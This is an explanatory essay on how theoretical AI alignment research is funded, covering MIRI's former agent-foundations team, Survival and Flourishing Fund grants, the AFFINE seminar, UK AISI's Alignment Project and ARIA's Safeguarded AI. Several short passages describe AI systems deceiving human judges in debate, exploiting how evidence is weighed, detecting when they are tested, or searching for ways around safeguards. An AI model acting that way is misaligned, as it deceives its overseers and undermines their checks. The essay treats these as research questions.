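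The same change led critics to complain that theorists were ignoring the systems developers had built. They pointed out that much of agent foundations would look the same whether future AI consisted of language models or something else. Defenders replied that anyone who wants to detect deception inside a language model first has to know what deception is, and that finding the parts of a network that are active when it deceives does not settle this. The network may also use those parts when processing text about other people's lies.

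Much of the older alignment theory described agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Many people considered it less relevant once language models dominated the field. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made it more relevant again, because developers trained them with more reinforcement learning than earlier chatbots. The reviewers found this heavier use of reinforcement learning worrying. The theory's renewed relevance also shows that how well a theory fits current systems is an unreliable guide to whether it will apply to later ones.

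### Whether there was time

Many people who valued theory still thought it would produce results too late. If AI systems far more capable than humans were only a few years away, a donor would gain little by funding research that needed another decade. The donor could instead fund evaluations, which governments and companies could use immediately, or policy work that might give researchers more time. In 2024 the careers adviser 80,000 Hours made AI governance its top recommendation, a place technical safety research had held for the previous four years. Newcomers were hearing that other work was more urgent, though this does not show that shorter timelines caused the change.

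Vladimir Nesov answered the argument about time in an April 2025 LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He pointed out that humans do not have to finish the research themselves. If AI systems become able to do alignment research, people can give them an incomplete agenda to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. Partial progress could therefore be valuable even to someone certain that transformative AI will arrive soon.

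The disagreement is about how much a half-finished theory would help AI researchers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a theory needs ten more years of human work, there is a 20 per cent chance of having that long, and the theory would then have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The usual argument for funding it counts only the resulting 2 per cent chance of success. Now suppose that, in the other 80 per cent of cases, the half-finished theory raises the chance that AI researchers solve the problem by five percentage points. That adds 4 percentage points to the overall chance of success, twice the original 2. If the half-finished theory raises their chance by only half a point, it adds 0.4 points and hardly changes the decision.

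There are reasons to expect the smaller figure. AI researchers that could finish a difficult theory might also reconstruct the unfinished part in a few days. People would also have to judge what the AI researchers produced, and the history of funding this work shows that people judge it badly. An AI system that could prove every theorem in an agenda might still choose the wrong theorems, and its human supervisors might not notice.

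But this difficulty is a reason to do some of the work beforehand. People who have spent years on a problem are better able to notice when an AI system has answered a different question. Nesov's argument therefore supports paying to keep some human experts in the field, as well as paying for what they write.

There is little direct evidence of how much current models help with agent foundations. Arb's work on its 2025 review was a small test of a related skill. The reviewers used language models to filter and sort thousands of links, and closely checked the results. They also asked a model to revise their classification of research agendas to fit the papers it was given, but the results weren't very good, and people still had to do this work. Grouping a field's papers under the right concepts is a modest version of what agent-foundations researchers do. Models have improved since then, so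 the result may not hold for newer ones.

ARC's 2026 contest is closer to the hand-off Nesov described. ARC's researchers spent years reducing part of their theory to a problem that a computer can score, then encouraged contestants to use language models on it. If AI systems improve the scores, they will have advanced a line of theory that began in 2021 with a question about honesty. But people had to find the scorable problem first, and most of agent foundations doesn't have one yet. A funder persuaded by Nesov would have reason to pay theorists to turn their private confusions into written questions that other people or AIs could work on.

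## How agent-foundations researchers were paid after MIRI closed their team

When MIRI announced that it was parting with its theorists, a reader asked how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the others would make a living. In August 2024, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured a grant. MIRI's deliberations over the closure had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant applications and job-hunting had then taken up more. He said he had decided, for his sanity, to stop worrying about money for a while and get back to research.

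Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue with the same work, which he calls the tiling agents programme. He wants to know when an AI system that can rewrite itself would preserve a given property, such as one that matters for safety. When a reader asked whether "tiling" simply meant accurate copying, Demski replied that the hard part is trust, because an agent cannot predict in detail what something more intelligent than itself will do. It therefore has to trust a successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. He also hopes to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

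### Donations from readers

Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where people pay writers and artists every month. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he would have liked it to, because people who thought his work was important would then be paying for it directly and he would not have to keep justifying it in grant applications.

Demski's readers pointed out that the sums were too small. One had signed up for $50 a month, partly because that was the highest level on offer, and calculated that Demski would need hundreds of such supporters to earn a salary. Raising $10,000 a month before fees, for example, would take 200 people giving $50 or 20 giving $500. The reader urged him to add much higher levels, including one at $10,000. Someone promptly took a $500 option, and the reader advised him to add a higher level whenever anyone bought the top one. Another reader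 suggested adding a Manifund page so that American donors could make tax-deductible gifts.

Direct donations suit a researcher who already has readers. One of Demski's new subscribers had learned things from his writing that affected their own research, which is a better basis for judging a theorist than most grantmakers have. But a theorist who wanted to keep results private, or who wrote for a dozen specialists, could not expect much from Patreon. Demski planned to publish more and was experimenting with holding his research calls in public. He had left MIRI feeling somewhat burned out by highly secret work, and he believed that the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research considerably, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

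### A shared home without a shared agenda

Meanwhile, the supporter who had drafted an open letter against the closure was helping the team look for a fiscal sponsor to receive donations and handle administration. A foundation that gives only to charities can use a sponsor to support two or three people who have no charity of their own. But a sponsor does not normally raise the money or guarantee anyone's salary, so it replaces only part of what an institute like MIRI provides.

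The supporter expected the arrangement to work for most of the former team, but worried that they had not yet agreed on a leader or a research agenda. The likeliest first step was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers, which might later become a more organised team. Another supporter thought pushing for a common agenda at this stage would be a mistake. If the researchers converged on one after exploring separately, that would be a good sign, but the organisation should not make it a goal. The first supporter mostly agreed, but both thought somebody should run the administration properly.

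This was a sensible way to organise research in a field that is still looking for its basic questions, but it made fundraising harder. Instead of assessing one agenda and its leader, a funder considering an umbrella group with five agendas has to assess all five or trust whoever chose the members. The group that emerged, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received what one person familiar with the effort called relatively small amounts. That person wanted somebody to turn AFFINE into a better home for the field, but expected the researchers to keep applying for money separately.

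### What the largest remaining funder paid

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants to AFFINE in its 2025 round, and others to several researchers and small groups that had applied in their own names. Some of the money came early as Speculation Grants, which the fund awards before its panels finish their work and then deducts from the final sum.

| Recipient | Total | Part awarded early | Charity receiving the money |
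|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | Half MIRI, half Ashgro |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 | $20,000 | Ashgro |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 | None | Ashgro |

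Sam Eisenstat was a member of MIRI's former team, Lorell works with Wentworth, and CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's research group. The six grants total about $1.47 million, or 4 per cent of the $34.33 million the fund recommended that year. Before it closed the team, MIRI alone spent several times the total of these six grants each year, though not all of it on theory.

The last column shows how much this work depends on fiscal sponsors. MIRI declined to sponsor its departing team in 2024, but a year later it was one of the two charities through which the fund would pay for Eisenstat's research. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, receives the money for both Wentworth and Lorell.

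The fund describes all six grants as general support, so the recipients can decide how and how quickly to spend the money. At the $180,000 a year that Wentworth received from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, his new grant would last about 17 months. CORAL's would last about as long if it paid one person at Kosoy's 2023 rate of $100,000 a year. At that rate, AFFINE's combined $244,000 would support three people for less than ten months, which helps explain why its members still had to look for their own funding.

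Early payment matters to someone living on grants. Wentworth had received more than three-quarters of his money before the panels finished, while Eisenstat's programme and AFFINE had received $20,000 each. If an early grant exceeds the final recommendation, the fund does not reduce it. For example, research led by James Payor received an early grant of $210,000, and the panels recommended $202,000.

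None of the six grants depended on raising matching donations, unlike most of the money for PIBBSS that year. MIRI itself received a recommendation of $1,607,000, more than the theorists' grants combined, but $1,392,000 of that depended on finding other donors. The remaining $215,000 was less than the theorists' combined total.

These six applicants also seem to have had broader support than PIBBSS. Besides its human recommenders, the fund used a simulated one, which valued each applicant at the average of all the recommenders' estimates. It awarded $147,000 to Eisenstat's programme and smaller sums to each of the other five, but nothing to PIBBSS or MIRI. One very enthusiastic recommender can raise an average, so this does not prove that most recommenders liked agent foundations. The panel concerned with fairness recommended no money for any of the six.

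Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who led MIRI when it parted with the team, sat on the six-member main panel, which recommended $251,000 for Eisenstat's programme and $43,000 for AFFINE. The fund publishes totals by panel, not by member, so the figures do not show how either man rated his former colleagues' work or whether he took part in those decisions.

Arb's 2025 review lists 20 papers and posts under natural abstractions, Kosoy's mathematics and tiling agents. This shows that the agendas were still active, but not which grants sustained them. People other than the grantees wrote some of the listed work, and some of the 2025 money arrived too late to pay for it.

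### Pricing a seminar

AFFINE is also the name of a month-long seminar for newcomers, first held in 2026 and created by Mateusz Bagiński, a former PIBBSS fellow. He and his colleagues wanted to gather about 35 people in a chateau in the Czech countryside to study how to align AI systems much more capable than humans, then pay about ten of them to continue for another 11 months.

The appeal for donations, Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), included the organisers' estimates of how much of the project's full value they could achieve at each level of funding. Few applicants offer such estimates. The last column below, calculated from the organisers' figures, shows how many percentage points each extra $10,000 would add on the way to each level.

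| Money raised | What it would pay for | Share of full value | Points per extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński's preparatory work | 6% | 3.0 |
| $130,000 | Still too little for the seminar | 9% | 0.3 |
| $180,000 | The seminar | 44% | 7.0 |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% | 4.3 |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and the full fellowship | 100% | 0.2 |

The value of donations jumps when there is enough money to hold the seminar, whereas in the simple S-process example given earlier, each dollar to an applicant was worth less than the one before. A donor who brings the total from $130,000 to $180,000 achieves far more than one who brings it from $20,000 to $130,000, although the later gift is useless without the earlier one. Donors therefore have a reason to wait for one another. One potential donor, niplav, apologised for playing a "game of chicken" with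 the other funders. Manifund reduces the risk of going first by returning pledges if a project misses its minimum goal.

To use such a table, a donor must also estimate the whole project's value, since 70 per cent of one applicant's plan may be worth less than 10 per cent of another's. Suppose a donor thinks the full programme would do as much good as $2 million spent elsewhere, so that each percentage point is worth $20,000. The $60,000 that turns a seminar into a minimal fellowship is then an excellent use of money, because it buys 26 points, worth $520,000. The final $1,376,000 buys only 30 points, worth $600,000, which makes it a poor use. Funding the full fellowship is worthwhile only if the donor values the whole programme at $4.6 million or more.

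Publishing the estimates allowed an outsider, Anton Makiievskyi, to challenge them. He asked how $60,000, which he took to pay for one fellow, could add almost as much value as the money for nine more. An organiser who goes by plex answered that it would support perhaps three to seven people on minimal stipends at a residence for researchers in Blackpool, England, but conceded that the curve probably overestimated what they could do on such a tight budget.

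By 16 February a private funder had agreed to cover the seminar's $179,520 budget. Nobody had yet paid for the other 11 months. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, had recommended giving at least $240,000. He argued that learning to approach the problem takes years and that a single month might be partly wasted without further support.

### An unusual promise, and an objection to it

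The organisers told donors that they did not expect novel and promising research during the programme, even if it lasted the full year. They wanted more people who understood the alignment problem, could explain it to governments, and could start organisations once money became plentiful. They thought the plan would fail if participants did not gain a deep understanding of the problem. This was more honest than promising theorems, but understanding is even harder for donors to observe than the quality of a paper.

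Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, objected that the organisers had no model of how to make people good at it. He suspected that "deep technical engagement" meant studying existing work. A researcher in this field has to notice a confusion and keep working on it from new angles, even with no obvious next step, until something becomes clear. Mayer had found that his own students avoided this by turning to an attractive but unimportant problem, or to studying a subject like linear algebra, which is hard but where the next step is clear. He thought only Wentworth had seriously tried to teach the necessary skills on any scale, and that even Wentworth had covered only a fraction of them.

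Bagiński replied that the team knew about these difficulties and would try to teach the skills, although he did not expect most participants to acquire them. He said the seminar came first because people who know the existing work can see which approaches fail and why. Those who picked up the main points fastest would be the most promising candidates for the longer training. He explained the order of teaching but said little about the method. His answer also meant that participants would mostly learn to do research during the 11 unfunded months.

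Richard Ngo thought a lot of progress could be made in agent foundations, but he was more worried about the choice of participants. The organisers wanted cooperative people who would care about saving the world. Ngo thought the first requirement might exclude some of the best scientists, and the second would favour a kind of motivation that makes people worse at open-ended theory. He wanted participants to come away finding the problem interesting rather than convinced that it was extremely hard. In reply, plex promised to make room for awkward and disagreeable people who cared about the truth, but still wanted participants who took the danger seriously.

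Most comments on the appeal were favourable, and several came from experienced researchers, but the commenters belonged to a small circle. Demski endorsed the project and trusted the taste of two organisers he knew, and other supporters also knew members of the team. Six commenters, including Mayer and Ngo, later appeared on the seminar's list of mentors. Their judgements may well be right, but a donor should not count them as six independent opinions.

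### What happened in the chateau

The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 with thirty participants and was budgeted at about $6,000 per person. The organisers received so many applications that they added a remote version, according to *Applications open for the online wing of the AFFINE*. Participants in the Czech Republic paid nothing for the course, their rooms or their food.

Good mentors were scarce, so the participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to list the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers had originally planned small fixed groups. Linda Linsefors, an experienced organiser of AI safety events, called that a mistake for a programme of this kind, and plex agreed that people would learn more by moving around and tutoring one another.

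Mayer had been right about the temptation to escape. *AFFINE a retrospective*, which the organisers published about a month after the seminar, admits that telling participants nobody would judge them on output was not enough. The participants did not believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing something legible. The organisers eventually made progress by saying outright that the aim was to do ambitious theory without expecting significant headway in a month.

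After two weeks there, participants were drifting towards presentable results, even though they had no grant to renew and no paper due. Funders are therefore not the only source of pressure to produce such results. But participants were hoping for places on a later fellowship, at least when they applied, and may have had that in mind.

On a scale of one to ten, participants gave an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The organisers warned against making much of these numbers. People who have just spent a month in a chateau with new friends tend to rate the experience highly, and participants can feel that a problem has become clearer without being any closer to solving it.

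The seminar also attracted people who wanted to work on policy or public communication. The organisers had considered this a flaw in a theory programme, but changed their minds when some of these participants said the seminar had helped them more than events designed for policy work. They now intend to reserve places for such people.

In the same account, the organisers argue that AI progress makes this training more valuable, because models are improving fastest on tasks with a reliable check and people will still have to find the right questions. They quote Demski, who said Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him because he could now keep making progress with it, which he could not do before. This is useful testimony from someone who works on agent foundations, but it is one researcher's experience. The organisers also assume that people can learn to find good questions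 in a programme like this one, and the ratings are not evidence of that.

### The next month and the next year

The longer fellowship was still a plan when the organisers asked for money again in the summer of 2026. The full version would have cost roughly $13,000 a month for each of ten fellows, including overheads, compared with about $8,000 a month for a PIBBSS affiliate. The minimal version needed only $60,000 more than the seminar, and the organisers estimated that this would be some of the most valuable money they could raise.

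Their new request on Manifund was much smaller. Bagiński and two colleagues from Orthogonal, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare the next seminar, scheduled for January. They planned to study Wentworth's training programme and MIRI's old workshops, and were discussing a collaboration with the organisers of PIBBSS. They also intended to teach the builder-breaker method that ARC used in its contest, and to leave more time each day for work at a whiteboard.

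Researchers who live on grants have another chance at funding in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million and planned to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn. To be guaranteed consideration, a theorist must first win a Speculation Grant, which means persuading someone to take an early risk on the work.

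## Government and foundation calls for theoretical research

In a call for proposals, a funder publishes a list of problems and invites people to apply for money to work on them. The funder has already decided which questions matter, so reviewers can concentrate on whether an applicant is likely to answer one. A theorist who wants a Speculation Grant, by contrast, has to find someone willing to take a risk on unfamiliar ideas. Calls usually include theory as part of established disciplines such as complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, whose experts already know how to check one another's work.

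The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened one such call, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI lists Canada's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the project's backers. The funding, about $20 million, was large for the subject. Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news site that gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

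In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants and another £12 million from new and existing partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says this brought the total available to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described the £27 million as already awarded. If the 60 grants did use the full sum, they averaged about £450,000, more than ten times the average from the Long-Term Future Fund. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

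In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI explained its support for theory in particular by arguing that some research should be useful even if today's dominant methods stop scaling, and that independent teams should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". It also said that its money would not influence which projects the fund chose.

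### Turning a concept into a problem

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorted the institute's research questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggested that specialists go straight to their own subject. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wanted to attract experts in complexity theory and other theoretical fields who had never worked on safety. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) advertised the fund to users of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check.

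Many of the questions for complexity theorists concern debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A dishonest system can hide one false step in an argument so long that its honest opponent cannot find the mistake. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Irving and two colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, the first system's claims will mostly be correct if both systems play as well as they can.

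The proof assumes an estimator that may need exponential time. If each extra claim doubled the work, 50 claims would take about a quadrillion steps. UK AISI suspects that no fast method exists in general. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, it invites applicants to prove this or find a counterexample, then look for natural assumptions that would make a fast method possible. A complexity theorist can start on this without first deciding whether debate will make AI safe.

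One of the more conceptual questions on the list is what it means for pieces of evidence to be independent. In an invented example, a judge gives a claim even odds, and an AI system then offers five pieces of evidence, each three times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. If the five are independent, the odds rise to 243 to 1, and the judge should be 99.6 per cent sure. If all five come from one source, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A deceptive system could exploit the difference. The institute wants a definition of independence that is strong enough to support its theorems and weak enough to hold in real arguments.

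It also asks for a definition of honesty, which was central to ARC's contest. The debate theorem shows that answers are correct, but correctness is impossible to guarantee for questions nobody can settle, so honesty should require less. The institute's first guess is that a model answers honestly if no small program of a specified kind can separate its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A model that meets this standard can still be wrong, but no easy computation would have exposed the error. ARC's human simulator would presumably fail the test, provided a small program could find signs of the theft in the predictor's internal state.

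No experiment can show that such a definition is the right one, so this is conceptual research. But applicants can demonstrate progress, because a better definition should let them prove the theorem under weaker assumptions, and a reviewer can check whether it does.

The list also has a heading for "moonshots" that would define new paradigms, but it has no subproblems, while debate protocols alone have ten. The suggested reading for moonshots includes work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, and another heading covers the heuristic arguments that ARC developed after its contest, so some agent-foundations researchers could find their subject in the call. The institute warned readers not to treat the amount of detail as a sign of importance, because the detail mostly reflected what its staff and their collaborators had been working on.

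That explanation raises a different concern, because Irving helped to invent debate and his institute was now offering other people money to improve it. In its LessWrong notice, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute defends the selection by arguing that the safety community underrates these areas. Grantees also have at least one group of researchers ready to use what they prove, which few theorists in earlier programmes could count on.

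### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement by DSIT, the institute's parent department.

Seven in eight applicants therefore failed at the first stage, a short expression of interest, and received no individual feedback. The institute's own research sponsors judged these expressions of interest, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The timetable allowed about a week between the deadline and the shortlist, although sponsors could start sooner on early applications. Outside experts appear to have read only the 101 full proposals.

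Applications to UK AISI had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the problem should be well defined, the plan should have clear objectives and expected outcomes, and the research should have "clear, tangible outputs". A theorist like Alex Altair would struggle to write such a plan honestly.

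Requiring a pass on every criterion makes it harder for conceptual proposals to win funding. As an invented example, if the five judgements are independent and a typical experimental proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing each one, it has about a 59 per cent chance of passing them all. A conceptual proposal with the same chances on three criteria, but a 50 per cent chance on each of feasibility and actionability, has about an 18 per cent chance. In the S-process, by contrast, one recommender's enthusiasm can make up for other people's doubts.

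Shortlisted applicants then had three or four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor. This partly addressed a complaint MIRI had made in 2016, that reviewers could not appreciate its work without much more discussion. But the sponsor could not sit on the final panel, in case they had become an advocate for the project. Anything the sponsor learned from these discussions could therefore reach the panel only through the written proposal.

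### Six of the grants

The institute and several recipients have publicly described six of the projects. The table classifies each by its main promised product. For mathematical theory, this is a formal model or theorem. For concept work, it is a definition or argument without a formal model or theorem. For experiment, it is a system, a tested method or measurements.

| Project | Recipients | Main product | Class |
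|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A general model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Mathematical theory |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale; Stephen Morris, MIT; colleagues | An economic theory of rules for AI systems | Mathematical theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, Stanford | An account of the data agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Mathematical theory (borderline) |
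| Scientist AI | LawZero | A system designed to be safe from the start | Experiment |
| Precision optimisation | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A more predictable training method, tested at scale | Experiment |
| Test awareness | Three principal investigators, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Findings on whether models can tell when people are testing them | Experiment |

Of the six projects, three are mathematical theory, three are experiments, and none is concept work. The third theory project might belong with the experiments, since Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes it in only one sentence. The six are not a random sample and cannot show the proportions among all 60, because the institute picked three to illustrate the range of its grants and the recipients' own institutions announced the other three.

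They do show that conceptual alignment research was funded when it took a mathematical form. Van Roy's project is the clearest case. To model how training produces a misaligned system, he has to decide what misalignment is, and no experiment can settle that for systems that do not exist yet. Choosing a definition is therefore part of the work, though he promised the funder a model.

Bergemann and Morris study how rules and information affect what people do when their interests differ. Economists already have models in which a sender tries to manipulate a receiver, and one question in the call was whether people could learn more from a deceptive AI system by restricting the form of its messages. They also plan to study memory, because developers can make an AI system forget, which nobody can reliably do to a human employee. A firm might let a system read confidential records to answer one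 question and then erase them from its memory. Economists have had little reason to include this possibility in standard models of incentives.

Silverstein is a theoretical physicist, the kind of recruit John Wentworth had hoped to attract to alignment. The training method she developed with G. Bruno De Luca is meant to reach solutions with known probabilities, whereas it is hard to predict which solutions today's methods will reach. She and Ganguli will test whether this helps people steer training towards aligned solutions. Wentworth had wanted physicists to work on the hardest conceptual problems, but this project has the experimental feedback that physicists are used to.

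Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant, and also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research priorities. The institute said it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and there is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision. The pool of experts is so small that a funder that excluded every adviser's organisation would lose either good advice or good applicants.

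### Applicants without an employer

The rules for independent researchers were confusing. The clarification document requires a lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which excludes most doctoral students. But it also says that independent researchers are welcome and that the institute will usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. An unemployed theorist could apply, but would need a host before being paid.

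The payment terms also favor institutions over individuals. The fund pays monthly in arrears, once grantees have reported on their milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a salary while it waits, but a person living on savings may not be able to. If the project fails, the funder may ask for part of the money back. The fund also does not pay for training, and it warned that applicants with no record of successful work were less likely to succeed.

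All six publicised grants went to people at universities, research institutes or an established nonprofit. Independent researchers may be among the other recipients, but some may be hard to identify because the host signs the agreement. The fund also allows individual consultants to work on a host's project, so theorists like Altair could take part, but they would be following someone else's plan.

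### ARIA's bet on mathematics

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, funded a narrower programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the programme director, wanted to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only if a computer could check a proof that the action was safe enough. The proof would depend on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes were unacceptable.

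In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker describe using this approach to verify AI-based business processes with probabilistic models. For example, if a system misclassifies 3 per cent of insurance claims and a human check catches nine-tenths of the mistakes, 0.3 per cent of claims remain misclassified. Software can do the same calculation for a process with millions of possible paths and prove an upper limit on the risk. The limit holds only if the model is accurate, which the proof cannot establish.

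ARIA also supported much more abstract mathematics. *Funded projects* lists teams working on category theory (the study of how mathematical structures fit together) and formal verification. The programme needed such work because a model of a power grid or a hospital has to combine many smaller models without contradiction. Another call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invited economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to study how people could govern the resulting technology. That call was open to researchers whose work didn't involve proofs, but its questions were closer to governance than to alignment.

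In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to train machine-learning models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that AI had improved so quickly that he expected many of the abilities he needed to appear without his funding. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues, PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not choose no team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

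ARIA put £18 million into the mathematical and software tools for its Safeguarded AI programme, according to the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*. Dalrymple thought rapid AI progress strengthened the case for this work, because a team that can rely on other people's AI models has more reason to build the mathematical framework in which to use them. Many people had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that theory would arrive too late. But ARIA was paying for tools within a framework Dalrymple had already chosen, which did little for theorists who wanted to question that framework.

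The revised plan also gave up a larger ambition. ARIA now thought countries were less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers, so it turned to making society more resilient. The research can still be useful for that purpose, but a mathematician who joined to help contain very powerful AI had to accept a new aim within about two years.

### Two foundation requests

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a broader call for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety, expecting to spend about $40 million in five months. Most areas called for experiments on language models, but at least four allowed theoretical work. One was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. Another was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's research. The other two were conceptual clarity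 about the risks from powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

The third of these topics is as direct an invitation to conceptual researchers as any large funder has made. Applicants could start with a 300-word expression of interest, so trying took little effort. But listing a topic made it eligible without reserving money for it, and the list does not show how theorists fared against applicants proposing experiments. Open Philanthropy's grants to PIBBSS that April do not show this either, because it classed them as community building.

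In *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, the foundation asked researchers to determine when "goal" is the right abstraction for predicting what a model will do. A model that seems to pursue a goal may be planning, following rules of thumb or playing a role that its prompt suggested. Adam Shimi had worked on much the same concept, and his grantmaker doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted. Schmidt Sciences avoided that difficulty by making prediction the test. If talk of goals helps researchers predict a model's behaviour in new situations, it is useful there, whether or not philosophers agree on what a goal is.

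This works for existing models, but it leaves open whether the same concept will fit later systems, which may plan in ways that current ones do not. Much of agent foundations is about those later systems.

### What reviewers can protect

The funders' main argument is that naming a problem gives applicants and reviewers a shared standard. Applicants know what would count as an answer, and reviewers can assess a proof without accepting a whole philosophy of AI risk. People the funders don't know can also compete. Regrantors tend to fund people they know, whereas the Alignment Project attracted applicants from hundreds of institutions. University researchers can also keep working after a grant ends because they still have a salary.

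Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, also favours formal guarantees because she thinks they suit cases where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure. A capable system that searches hard for a way around a safeguard will find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test, so the remaining danger is that the assumptions may not hold.

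Peer review helps least in judging those assumptions. A complexity theorist can confirm that a debate protocol works when arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts do not change the conclusion, but this does not establish whether real arguments are stable. The institute acknowledges in its list that one assumption in its theorems, that everybody knows where the unstable steps are, is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. MIRI's reviewers in 2016 could likewise check its mathematics more easily than its relevance. In a call for proposals, the funder's staff settle much of the question of relevance in advance, when they write the list.

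If the staff choose badly, many grants can fail together. Suppose each research agenda has a 10 per cent chance of mattering. The chance of funding at least one that matters is 10 per cent if ten grants all go to the same agenda, and 65 per cent if they are spread over ten independent agendas. The Alignment Project reduced this risk by spreading its money over several disciplines, but its staff and advisers still chose the questions, so their mistakes could affect every discipline.

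The argument against naming specific problems is that, in a field like Altair's, stating the problem precisely is the hardest part. Funders who pay only for work on a well-defined problem depend on earlier donors to have paid for the vaguer work of defining it, as ARC's donors did before its contest.

Turing's example, which Altair used to defend his field, supports both sides. Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement in a formal system of logic. To answer him, Turing first had to define a mechanical procedure, and the definition became more important than the answer. A named problem can therefore lead to a new concept. But Hilbert did not require milestones, and a panel looking for a feasible plan with tangible outputs might have chosen a safer proposal over one to invent an imaginary machine.

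Some work like Turing's could fit under the Alignment Project's questions about honesty and independence, and more could fit under its moonshots heading, at least on paper. Neither offers much to someone who thinks debate is the wrong starting point but cannot yet say what should replace it.

### Grants too recent to judge

The Alignment Project recommended that projects last from 6 to 24 months. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement, *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), for instance, describes two years of funding for five full-time researchers. Grants that began around the February 2026 announcement could therefore run until early 2028, and it is too early for any of them to have produced work that has lasted or been widely used. ARIA's teams have had longer, but work on its enlarged set of tools began only after the change of course in late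 2025.

In February the institute promised a second round that summer, but by August it had closed applications and said that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run other academic grant programmes. A professor whose first-round proposal failed can wait for one of those, but an independent theorist who prepared for the summer round has to look for money elsewhere.
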